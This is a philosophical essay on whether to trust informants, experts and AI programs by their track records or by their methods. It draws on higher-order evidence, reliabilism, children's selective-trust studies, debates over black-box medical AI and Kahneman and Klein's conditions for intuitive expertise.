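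If each forgery cost him only £1,000, the threshold would be 0.5 and he should carry on buying despite the flag. If each cost him £99,000, the threshold would be 0.99 and, going by Nora's record, he would only just break even on the paintings she is best at. So two dealers could agree about her record, the flag and all the probabilities, yet only one might be right to rely on her, because a forgery would cost them different amounts. People could easily mistake this difference for a disagreement about how trustworthy she is.

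### When the doubt is about your own thinking

The dealer has doubts about somebody else, but philosophers have argued more about people who get evidence that their own thinking is faulty, which they call higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines it as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, epistemic performance or evidential situation. Philosophers seriously dispute whether such evidence should change what you believe. If it shouldn't, one might wonder whether the flag should have changed the dealer's mind about Nora.

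The usual example is a pilot who may be short of oxygen. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She is 50% confident at first, then reads her gauges, reasons correctly and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that for the past several minutes she has had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing, and that pilots in this state do no better than chance at evaluating such readings. She is in fact fine, but she has every reason to believe the warning. Many philosophers think she should go back to about 50%.

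That is what would happen if she treated herself as an instrument. Let p be your probability for a claim before an instrument reports on it, and let r be the chance that the instrument is right, whether the claim is true or false. If the instrument reports that the claim is true, your new probability is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

When r is 0.5, this equals p, so the report makes no difference. For example, if you are 80% sure that a wall is red, look at it, and then learn that your colour vision is no better than chance, you should go back to being 80% sure.

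But it's hard to justify treating the pilot in this way. Before takeoff, she would have said that those gauge readings meant there was enough fuel, regardless of the state of her brain during the flight. Under the standard rule for revising probabilities, her new probability for a claim should be the one she previously gave it on the supposition that she would get this evidence. She has now got it, so by that rule she should stay confident. According to the paper, an unreliable friend or thermometer doesn't raise this problem, because you would have said in advance that a reading from a broken thermometer was worth very little.

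Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, illustrates the same contrast with a scientist who will get an experimental result on Monday. On Sunday, she should judge that the result would show little if a power surge had upset her instrument, and she should think the same on Monday if she learns about a surge. She should also judge on Sunday that the result would strongly support her hypothesis even if somebody had drugged her coffee with something that distorts reasoning. Yet if she learns on Monday that her coffee was drugged, she shouldn't be confident in the hypothesis, because she can no longer trust her own judgement of what the result shows.

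Christensen's explanation is that a person in this position has to set aside, or "bracket", some of her reasons even though they are perfectly good. His clearest case is a logic puzzle. All bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. You work this out, and then learn that the experimenters have given you a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong without noticing. You may be one of the other 20%, but you can't reasonably argue that you must be immune because your answer is obviously correct. The people who were affected said the same thing in the videos you saw beforehand. Roxanne makes a similar mistake when she checks whether her fuel gauge is accurate by reading the same gauge.

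A friend who knows about the drug has no reason to change her mind about Ferdinand, because nobody has drugged her. Christensen takes this to be typical of higher-order evidence, since its force often depends on whose thinking is in doubt.

Someone relying on an informant is in a simpler position than the pilot. An air traffic controller who can't see the gauges might hear the pilot say that the plane has enough fuel, then learn that the cabin has lost pressure. The controller has no reasoning of her own about the gauges to set aside. She has only the pilot's report, which she can treat exactly as she would a thermometer reading. If she could also see the gauge readings, she could work out the fuel herself, and the pilot's oxygen wouldn't matter to her. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) apply the theory of higher-order evidence to the cross-examination of witnesses, where the people who have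 to revise their beliefs are also judging someone else's thinking.

The listener's position is simpler only while she can trust her own judgement of the evidence about the source. If the dealer had calculated the 0.47 after two nights without sleep, he would also have reason to doubt his own judgement, as the pilot does.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, doubts that higher-order evidence is as powerful as Christensen and others claim. Her example is a mountaineer who has checked his anchor and rope several times before abseiling, and then gets evidence that the altitude may be impairing his reasoning. Suppose his reasoning was faultless. On an ordinary view, his belief that the anchor is safe is justified because he reached it by following correct rules of reasoning. To say that he should still give it up, we have to add that a justified belief also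 requires having no strong evidence that the belief is flawed. But then two correct rules seem to conflict, since one requires him to believe that the anchor is safe and the other requires him to suspend judgement.

She considers three possible ways out: a single, very complicated rule covers every case, the rules have an order of priority, or people sometimes face dilemmas in which whatever they believe is wrong. She finds problems with all three and concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. In one of her examples, you learn that a drug has made you likely to make mistakes whenever you revise your probabilities in light of new evidence. If you then revise your probabilities to account for the drug, you shouldn't trust that revision either.

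Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that some theories of higher-order defeat escape her main argument. Two other problems she raises threaten those theories too, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Lasonen-Aarnio's doubts extend beyond the pilot and the mountaineer. She says in a footnote that her intuitions about ordinary cases of defeat are no different, and that the problems cast doubt on this way of thinking more generally. But she allows that revising probabilities in the usual way seems to handle many of the ordinary cases, such as an object that looks red under a red light. The dealer is revising probabilities in this way. He needs only the claim that flagged valuers are wrong about reframed paintings more often than unflagged ones, which his figures imply, and not a rule that evidence of a flaw defeats a belief. Even if Lasonen-Aarnio is right and the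 mountaineer may rationally go on believing that the anchor is safe, a companion who can't inspect the anchor has good reason not to clip on to it.

A track record can also help someone who doubts herself, if she built it under the conditions that now make her doubt herself. In Christensen's example, a medical resident learns that he has been awake for 36 hours, and Christensen mentions that the resident might know how badly he has diagnosed patients in that state before. Such a record could equally be reassuring. If the pilot had once done a hundred fuel calculations in a low-oxygen chamber, and an instructor had found them all correct, she would have a good answer to ground control. Her answer wouldn't be circular, because it wouldn't rest on the reasoning about the gauges that is now in doubt. A perfect record from flights with plenty of oxygen wouldn't help her, just as Nora's thousand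 extra paintings in original frames didn't help the dealer.

### Evidence from young children

Children seem to get part of this right by the age of four, before they can do the arithmetic. *When Being Right Is Not Enough* (Einav and Robinson, 2011) tested whether children care how an informant came to be accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough* describes the procedure. A child held up pictures of an elephant, a cow and a rabbit for two puppets to name. Both puppets named every animal correctly, but one always did so alone and the other always had help from a teddy bear. The experimenters then took the teddy bear away, gave the child a picture of a mongoose, and asked which puppet could say what it was.

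Three-year-olds chose the two puppets equally often. Four- and five-year-olds were more likely to choose the one that had managed without help. In a second study, four-year-olds were also more likely to believe the unaided puppet than the helped one.

Like the two kinds of valuer, the two puppets have identical records but different methods, and the change of conditions affects only one of the methods. If Ted had stayed and had known what a mongoose was, the helped puppet would have been as good a choice as the other. So a preference for the unaided puppet shows that the children looked beyond accuracy, but it doesn't show that they understood why Ted's absence mattered. They might simply have taken asking for help as a sign of ignorance.

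Three-year-olds do pay attention to track records, despite their indifference between Einav and Robinson's puppets. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, showed 21 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds films in which two women named familiar objects, then gave conflicting names for unfamiliar ones. When one woman had always been right and the other had been right a quarter of the time or never, both age groups trusted the more accurate one. When one had been right three-quarters of the time and the other never, only the four-year-olds trusted the more accurate one. A three-year-old who looks for a perfect record would have no way to choose between the two puppets, because both had always been right.

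A later experiment removed the obvious clue of asking for help. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, hid toy animals under three cups and told children that one of two puppets had peeked. Both puppets then correctly named the animals under two of the cups. One named each animal before lifting the cup, and the other lifted the cup and looked before naming the animal. This is close to Maher's contrast between a person who predicts coin tosses and one who reads them back. Of 64 four- and five-year-olds, 44 said that the puppet who spoke first had peeked, and 48 said that it knew what was under the last cup. If the children had been guessing, about half would have chosen that puppet each time, so most made the inference but many didn't.

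In further experiments, Aboody and colleagues replaced the animal under the last cup without the puppets' knowledge, so having peeked no longer helped. They say the results suggest that children keep track of how someone acquired their knowledge and may use this to work out what that person won't know. The dealer's task with a reframed painting is closer to this than to simply preferring the more knowledgeable puppet.

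Children also seem to notice when a perfect record was too easy to get. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, some speakers told children only tautologies, which are bound to be true, and others made informative claims that the children couldn't check. When later learning the names of new objects, the children preferred to ask and believe the informative speakers, though nobody had shown that those speakers were ever right. By age five, this preference was clear on every measure. Giving no credit for tautologies is sensible, but an informative speaker may still be wrong about everything.

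Preschoolers are less good at judging mistakes. Aboody and colleagues cite earlier work by Nurmsoo and Robinson in which preschoolers failed to distinguish a blindfolded person who misnamed an object from someone who misnamed it despite seeing it clearly.

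## Is a reliable record enough when the mechanism is unknown?

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971. People took it in the meantime because it worked. They had a good record and almost no evidence about the mechanism, as most of us do with most of what we rely on, whereas the art dealer had a test result suggesting that Nora judged paintings by their frames.

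Reliabilism, which Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), is the theory of justification that best suits those who think a reliable record is enough. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as seeing something nearby in good light, but not wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. This fits ordinary cases well, since few people can explain how their eyes work, yet they are justified in believing what they see.

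### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour (1980), in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge*, describes Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance produces a true belief that the President is in New York, so reliabilism seems to imply that the belief is justified. BonJour argues that it is not, because as far as Norman can tell, the belief is only a hunch, and it would be irrational of him to rely on it.

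Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990) gives a similar case that doesn't involve the supernatural. A surgeon puts a device in Mr Truetemp's head, without telling him, that measures the temperature and makes him think of the right figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He now thinks it is 104 degrees, and he is right. Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know this, because he has no idea that his thoughts about the temperature are accurate.

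People's reactions to the Truetemp case aren't very stable. In *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) found that people were more willing to say Truetemp knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing if they had just read about someone who clearly had it.

Neither BonJour's Norman nor Lehrer's Truetemp has a track record, so even if BonJour and Lehrer are right, their stories are a problem only for the claim that reliability is enough even when nobody has checked it. Suppose Norman writes down 300 of his hunches about the President, checks each one against the next day's newspaper, and finds that all 300 are right. He then has a good reason to believe his next hunch, although he still can't say where it comes from, and BonJour could accept that this belief is justified. A patient whose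 doctor used an untested AI program that happened to be excellent would be in the position Norman was in before he checked his hunches.

### No evidence and bad evidence

Before introducing Norman, BonJour describes other clairvoyants who have evidence against their own powers. Casper has often checked his clairvoyant beliefs, and they have always turned out to be false. Maud ignores a great deal of scientific evidence from her friends that clairvoyance is impossible. Each then forms a true belief through a power that is reliable in the circumstances. Casper's evidence is about his track record and Maud's is about the mechanism, while Norman has neither kind.

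Goldman's 1979 paper already had an answer to the cases of Casper and Maud. In it, Jones's parents tell him a convincing but false story that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his apparent memories of that time aren't real. Jones has good reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing the memories. Goldman thinks these beliefs are unjustified even though Jones's memory is reliable, so he adds a clause about defeating evidence. A belief from a reliable process is justified if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief if he had also used it. Both Jones and Maud had such a process available, since he could have taken proper account of what his parents said and she could have taken account of the science.

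The clause doesn't obviously apply to Norman, who has no such evidence to ignore. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman replies that Norman should have reasoned that if he had a power like this, he would probably have noticed some sign of it. On this view, a lack of evidence about a mechanism can count against it when you would expect to have evidence. That is plausible for clairvoyance, which would be astonishing, but much less plausible for a painkiller, because pharmacologists often take decades to find out how a drug works.

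The clause is also harder to apply when an informant has a good record. You would have stopped believing the man beside your car if you had considered only his blindfold, but not if you had also considered his hundred correct descriptions. Goldman's wording doesn't settle which of these matters. The sensible reading is that the listener should use all her evidence, but she still has to weigh the record against the blindfold herself.

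### London's argument about medicine

The ethicist Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine should ask AI systems for validated accuracy and shouldn't insist on explanations. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who demand explanations from AI assume that medical experts can explain why their own decisions are right.
2. Often the experts can't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.
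3. Plausible theories about how a disease or treatment works have often been wrong, and patients have suffered because doctors trusted them.
4. Careful testing can establish that something works even if nobody can explain it.
5. The most accurate AI systems are often the hardest to explain, so a demand for explanations could leave patients with less accurate ones.

London concludes that hospitals should specify exactly what a system is for and then test how well it does that.

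The fifth premise is disputed. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, accepts that models people can understand aren't always weaker, and that they are useful for tasks such as predicting whether offenders will reoffend. But he says that for many other important uses, models nobody can understand have produced the best results.

The second premise is true, but it covers only treatments whose mechanism is unknown. Nobody before 1971 had found a reason why aspirin couldn't work. Homeopathy is a better comparison for the blindfolded man, because manufacturers dilute many remedies until probably no molecule of the original substance is left. If a small trial found that such a remedy worked, most doctors would rightly suspect a fault in the trial. A long series of large, well-run trials would be harder to dismiss. So London's examples support relying on a treatment that nobody understands, but they don't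 show how many good results would outweigh a mechanism that looks bad.

### A plausible theory and a harmful drug

The best-known case for London's third premise is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and they are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives, and many prescribed them.

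The trial's organisers first gave patients the drugs openly, and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to keep taking encainide or flecainide, and 743 to take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after ten months on average, 63 patients taking the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 taking the placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the difference came from fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

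As the theory held, extra beats are associated with a higher risk of death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs also had a dangerous effect on the heart that the theory left out. A doctor who checked only whether the extra beats went away would have thought every patient in the trial was responding well.

This is a strong reason against accepting a treatment because its mechanism sounds good, but a weaker reason to ignore a mechanism that sounds bad. A drug saves lives only if every step in the explanation holds and nothing else interferes, so one failed step can be enough to make it fail. Shen finds the same difference in AI. If a model recognises chocolate sauce in photographs by looking for spoons, it will probably make mistakes when there is no spoon. But dozens of reassuring discoveries about how a model reasons wouldn't establish that it will do well. Even a failed step isn't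 conclusive, since there may be another way to get the right answer, like the blindfolded man's earpiece.

### Whether medicine needs both kinds of evidence

Some philosophers think that medicine has never relied on outcomes alone. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson (2007) argue that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, for instance that treated patients die less often, and evidence that a mechanism connects the two. Philosophers now call this the Russo-Williamson thesis.

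Track records and evidence about mechanisms each make up for a weakness in the other. Patients who take a drug may do better by chance, or because healthier people are more likely to take it, and a known mechanism makes these explanations less likely. But a mechanism may be real and still do no good overall, because other mechanisms cancel it out. Encainide, for example, suppressed extra heartbeats but did not benefit patients overall.

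Critics object that doctors have often been right to accept a treatment before anyone understood it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among the mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848. He blamed particles from corpses that the doctors had handled, but this didn't fit the medical theories of the time, and many of his colleagues rejected the practice. If they did so because they required evidence of a mechanism, as the Russo-Williamson thesis does, many mothers died because of that requirement.

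Defenders reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, and doctors don't need to know what it is. This makes the thesis more plausible but much less demanding. A large randomised trial that rules out chance and bias is good evidence that some mechanism connects the treatment to the recovery. The trial then supplies both kinds of evidence, and it's unclear what else the thesis requires. The blindfolded man's record would meet the same requirement.

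Knowing the mechanism matters more when doctors want to apply a result to people unlike those in the trial, such as children or patients with kidney disease. It also matters when they want to act on a prediction, because a program can predict deaths well without identifying anything that causes them. A well-known pneumonia model, for example, rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

### Computational reliabilism

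Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing a program's output if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time.

Durán judges whether a program is reliable from three groups of indicators:

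- **Technical performance:** how accurate the program is, how it does on unfamiliar data, and how well similar methods have worked before.
- **Scientific practice:** whether the program makes proper use of established concepts and theories, and whether its developers had the right expertise.
- **Social scrutiny:** whether the program's outputs have survived debate, attempts at replication and tests such as clinical trials.

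Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched medical papers and data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could leave some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, vulnerable to other viruses. The team that had used the system accepted this limit. Durán counts this exchange as part of what made the system's output trustworthy.

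According to Durán, computational reliabilism treats good performance as necessary but not sufficient. He sets aside transparency, by which he means justifying an output by showing how the program's internal steps led to it. One reason, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out, is that such a computation has too many steps for a human to examine and justify each one. Durán also argues that it would be circular to justify an output by the same functions that produced it. But that argument would also make it circular for an accountant to check a total by going through the working, and it isn't, because she judges each step by the rules of arithmetic.

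### The criminal-face classifier

Durán's case against transparency rests largely on a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC. When they retrained it with the two labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

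By Durán's definition, transparency justifies believing a program's output if someone shows how the program reached it and there are reasons to believe that account. Wu and Zhang could truthfully say that their program had measured a man's eyes and mouth and found them typical of the criminals in its data. Transparency would then justify believing that he is a criminal. Computational reliabilism rejects the program because nothing in it draws on what psychologists, sociologists or lawyers know about crime.

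Durán is right to reject the program, but the example is unfair to advocates of transparency, who don't usually commit to approving of whatever they find inside a program. Durán concedes in a footnote that someone who favours explanations could use them to show that the program ignored everything scientifically relevant. His own objection also depends on knowing that the program uses only faces, which is evidence about its mechanism in the ordinary sense. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a university course on misleading uses of data, noticed that the non-criminals in the published photographs seemed to be smiling slightly, and suggested that the program might be detecting smiles.

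The record was also less impressive than it sounds. The AUC of 0.954 is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen criminal than to a randomly chosen non-criminal, but Durán takes it to mean that the program was right about 95% of the time. About 40% of the photographs were of criminals, far more than in any ordinary crowd. Suppose the program classifies 90% of each group correctly, and you use it on 1,000 people, ten of whom are criminals. It will flag nine of the ten and 99 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags will be innocent. You can work this out without looking inside the program or knowing anything about criminology.

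### What the critics say

Humphreys objects that a low error rate can hide a terrible mistake. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with a face-recognition program that has nearly always identified the right suspect and then identifies an innocent person. One mistake hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough that we should stop calling the program reliable.

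Durán also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had set aside. The software's record on Ariane 4 could never have revealed this fault, but Durán says that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program itself, would have caught it.

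He replies to Humphreys that we may go on trusting the program after a serious error if the error was a fluke. To find out, he says, we should run it again under similar conditions and see whether it makes the same mistake. This would identify a passing hardware fault, but few other errors. Shen points out that these programs always give the same output for the same input, so most of their mistakes will recur.

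If an error comes from changed conditions, Durán recommends suspending trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. For example, border officials should stop relying on a face-recognition program when travellers start wearing surgical masks. He accepts that reliability can be local in other ways too. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors.

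Durán also proposes an "anti-defeat clause", which lets people keep relying on an indicator until a better one becomes available that would change their minds. Someone who judged the criminal-face program by its facial measurements should stop relying on them once she learns that theories of crime offer a better standard. The clause is less help when nobody has thought of the right indicator. For example, the American system NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán leaves such cases to doctors and the wider scientific community, who can check a patient's history and overrule the program.

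The advice about masks is sound, but the officials have to realise that masks matter. They can work this out before the first masked traveller arrives if they know that the program relies on the shape of the mouth. With only its record, they may have to learn it from the program's mistakes.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that a computational tool's internal features are indispensable to its reliability and that opacity raises a special problem about errors. He also questions how indicators of reliability pass justification on to a program's results. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, answer that a program's internal properties can count as one indicator among others, though often an optional one. They say that monitoring and clear procedures for reporting problems will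 make failures detectable. In response to the question about justification, they call for many indicators that outsiders can inspect and challenge.

In their first answer, they concede much of Alvarado's position. If internal evidence can count at all, they disagree with him only about when it is optional, and it wasn't optional for Ariane 5. Monitoring is useful, but it mostly detects failures that have already started.

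### Testing without looking inside

Shen's view is close to London's but more sweeping. He argues that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He says people instead need to be able to run the model whenever they like.

He treats an AI system as a tool that turns inputs into outputs. Trusting it means expecting it to succeed at particular tasks on a particular range of inputs, which he calls a trust contract. Anyone who can run the model at will can test it on any task and any data, so they can judge whether it will meet the contract without understanding how it works. He therefore thinks interpretability isn't necessary for trust. He thinks it isn't sufficient either, because reading a complicated program is a poor substitute for trying it out. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code: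 "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." People likewise expect a new drug to go through trials, however good the theory behind it.

The argument for the first half works only if you can test the model under the conditions in which you will rely on it. If those conditions differ from past ones, you may not be able to. Even if you can run the model on any data you have, you won't have next year's data, or you won't yet know the right answers. Shen recognises that you can estimate the model's performance directly when data from the contract are available, but otherwise have to infer it from other evidence. He mentions early medical models that people tested at one hospital and wrongly expected to work at another.

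He also says that interpretability can help in this situation, because it may reveal a model's limits with little or no new data. This is in tension with his claim that running the model is always sufficient. You can always run it on substitute data, but the conclusion you draw may be weak. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly want experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards, but experts can't check predictions against outcomes that haven't happened yet.

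Suppose a new lung disease appears, and a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray program will recognise it. No confirmed cases exist yet to test the program on. The hospital can test it on other lung diseases, but to choose ones that resemble the new disease in the ways that matter, the hospital needs to know which features of an X-ray the program uses.

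## Judging human experts by record and by method

Suppose two cancer specialists disagree about whether a patient should take a new drug. She can't try them out on test cases, as a hospital can with an X-ray program, and she doesn't know enough about cancer to settle the question herself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help her choose between them:

- the arguments each expert gives
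- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of them, including their degrees and other qualifications
- any interests or biases that might distort their opinions
- their track records

Only the track record is direct evidence about outcomes, or how often each specialist has been right. Interests and biases are evidence about process, because they affect how a specialist forms an opinion or whether she reports it honestly. The arguments would be evidence about the drug itself if the patient could follow every step, but then she would hardly need to trust anyone. Usually she can't, so Goldman suggests that she watch how the debate goes. If one specialist answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. This is also evidence about process, though a well-coached specialist can seem just as knowledgeable.

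Qualifications are second-hand evidence of both an expert's record and her method, since examiners look at a candidate's methods as well as her answers. A colleague's agreement is evidence about whether a specialist's opinion of a drug is right. If the colleague would endorse the opinion 80% of the time if it were right and only 40% of the time if it were wrong, her endorsement doubles the odds that it is right. But her endorsement adds nothing if she would have echoed the specialist either way, just as a second newspaper's report adds nothing if it was copied from the same agency as the first. So Goldman wouldn't tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on a few leaders.

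He thinks the track record "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". Novices can sometimes check an expert's answers afterwards without learning the subject, which they can't do with the expert's reasoning. The other evidence also tends to depend on somebody's record. A diploma, for example, is weak evidence unless the people who award it know the subject, and a good way to find that out is to check whether they get things right.

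### Who paid for the study

To show that interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies.

If both groups studied equally good drugs, about 33 of every 100 company-funded studies avoided an unfavourable conclusion that they would have reached with a nonprofit funder. That is about a third of the 95 that weren't unfavourable, so the patient should be wary if one specialist relies on them. But companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, and if so, the difference between the groups exaggerates the bias. The figures aren't a track record for either group, because they don't show which conclusions were correct, and the nonprofit studies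 may have been too harsh.

The patient can also infer from the funding which way a mistake is likely to go. If researchers funded by a drug's maker conclude that the drug is poor value, she has more reason than usual to believe them.

### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that novices can't use these kinds of evidence to settle a real dispute, because using them properly takes expertise that novices lack. A practised industry spokesman may out-argue a climate scientist. Scientists rely on one another's work all the time, so you have to know a field well to tell a sound consensus from groupthink. Qualifications don't settle long disputes either, because both sides usually have them. Each side can also accuse the other of having a financial motive, since many scientists' salaries depend on winning grants.

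Levy thinks people use this evidence to extend trust they already have. If you trust a university, you trust the people it gives degrees to. Someone who starts out trusting bad sources can be just as conscientious and still end up trusting bad experts. The patient has to trust researchers and a medical journal even for the figures of 5% and 38%.

Levy also argues against judging experts by their track records. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the brakes then work, you know that he can fit brake pads, but you don't know that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, you would have to compare many drivers assigned to mechanics at random. On larger questions, such as the effects of a recession, even experts disagree about what happened, so a novice can hardly score their forecasts. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and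 North America, and more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer in richer countries. Other research finds that overall death rates tend to fall in a recession.

Levy is right about records on questions like these, but his objection weakens judgements about method more than it weakens records in general. The driver can't tell what would have happened if he had kept the old pads, and neither could a trained mechanic who hadn't seen them. When the outcome is visible, a novice can check it without special knowledge. Anyone in Santa Fe can see whether a predicted eclipse happens, but checking the calculations behind the prediction requires a knowledge of astronomy.

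Levy admits that some records are easy to check, but says that disputes about such matters don't last, so the record has usually settled them before a novice starts to wonder whom to believe. Levy may be right about long public disputes like the one over climate change. But ending disputes quickly is hardly a fault in a kind of evidence, and most people who consult a mechanic or a doctor aren't taking part in a long public dispute.

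Deciding which past cases matter is harder for the novice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people disagreed about whether epidemiologists or economists should advise governments on lockdowns. An epidemiologist's record of predicting infections isn't evidence of how well she can weigh infections against lost jobs and loneliness. To decide whether that record is relevant, you need to know something about how she reaches her conclusions, and Levy's objection applies to that knowledge.

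### When everyone can see the records

Records can also mislead people who can see all of them and read them correctly. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and revises her opinion, with some random error. Everyone can see how accurate everyone else's predictions of the tosses have been. On average, the community was less accurate when the scientists also drew on the opinions of those with the best records than when they formed their opinions alone.

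Early on, some scientists have good records because they were lucky. Others adopt their opinions, and the mistakes spread. Soon everyone believes much the same thing, so their records hardly distinguish the better scientists from the worse ones. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who estimates the chance at 70% will outscore someone who estimates it at 72%, but by so little that it would take thousands of tosses to be confident which of them was better.

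Accuracy improved a great deal when the scientists waited until they had records from 50 tosses before listening to anyone. Huang also tried making half of them choose at random whom to listen to, which helped less because they sometimes listened to people who were bad at the task. The model is very simple, and she discusses a more optimistic one by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which scientists slowly learn whom to consult and the unreliable ones end up consulting the reliable ones. But her result is a reason to be careful with Goldman's suggestion that experts with proven records can vouch for others, because if the experts have been copying one another's opinions, their reputations may owe much to early luck.

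### Predicting reliability from the job

Sometimes the patient can estimate how reliable an expert is without seeing any record. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask when to trust a professional's intuition, meaning a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. They expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career studying mistakes in judgement and Klein had spent much of his studying experts, such as firefighters, who decide well under pressure. But they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues, signs that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn those cues.

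The conditions follow from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is just recognition. A cue in the situation matches something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. The expert doesn't need to know what the cue is. In one hospital, nurses caring for newborn babies could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who knew only about adults might have thought the nurses' method was backwards.

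If an experienced fire commander feels that a building is about to collapse, you have good reason to leave, even if you know nothing about his past judgements. Burning buildings give early signs of collapse, and he has seen many fires. You have much less reason to buy a share because an experienced trader feels that it is about to rise. Any public information that reliably predicted the rise would already have affected the price, so the trader has probably had no cue to learn.

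Kahneman and Klein compare these conditions with two lists of professions that the psychologist James Shanteau drew up in 1992. Studies had found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, among others. They had found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts, among others. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but bad at spotting signs of fraud. Such uneven skill is common, so anyone using a person's job to predict their reliability should do so for a particular task.

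The method works better for ruling experts out than for ruling them in, because nobody can learn cues that don't exist, but people may fail to learn the ones that do. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of chances to learn which players would succeed but paid too much attention to how players looked. The evidence for skilled professions is also somewhat weak, because researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues rather than by measuring how often they are right.

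You sometimes need track records to judge whether an environment is predictable. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that highly trained experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein conclude that nobody can do the task, since history depends on too many accidents. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on the experts' failures. Once you have reached it, you can apply it to a forecaster whose record you have never seen.

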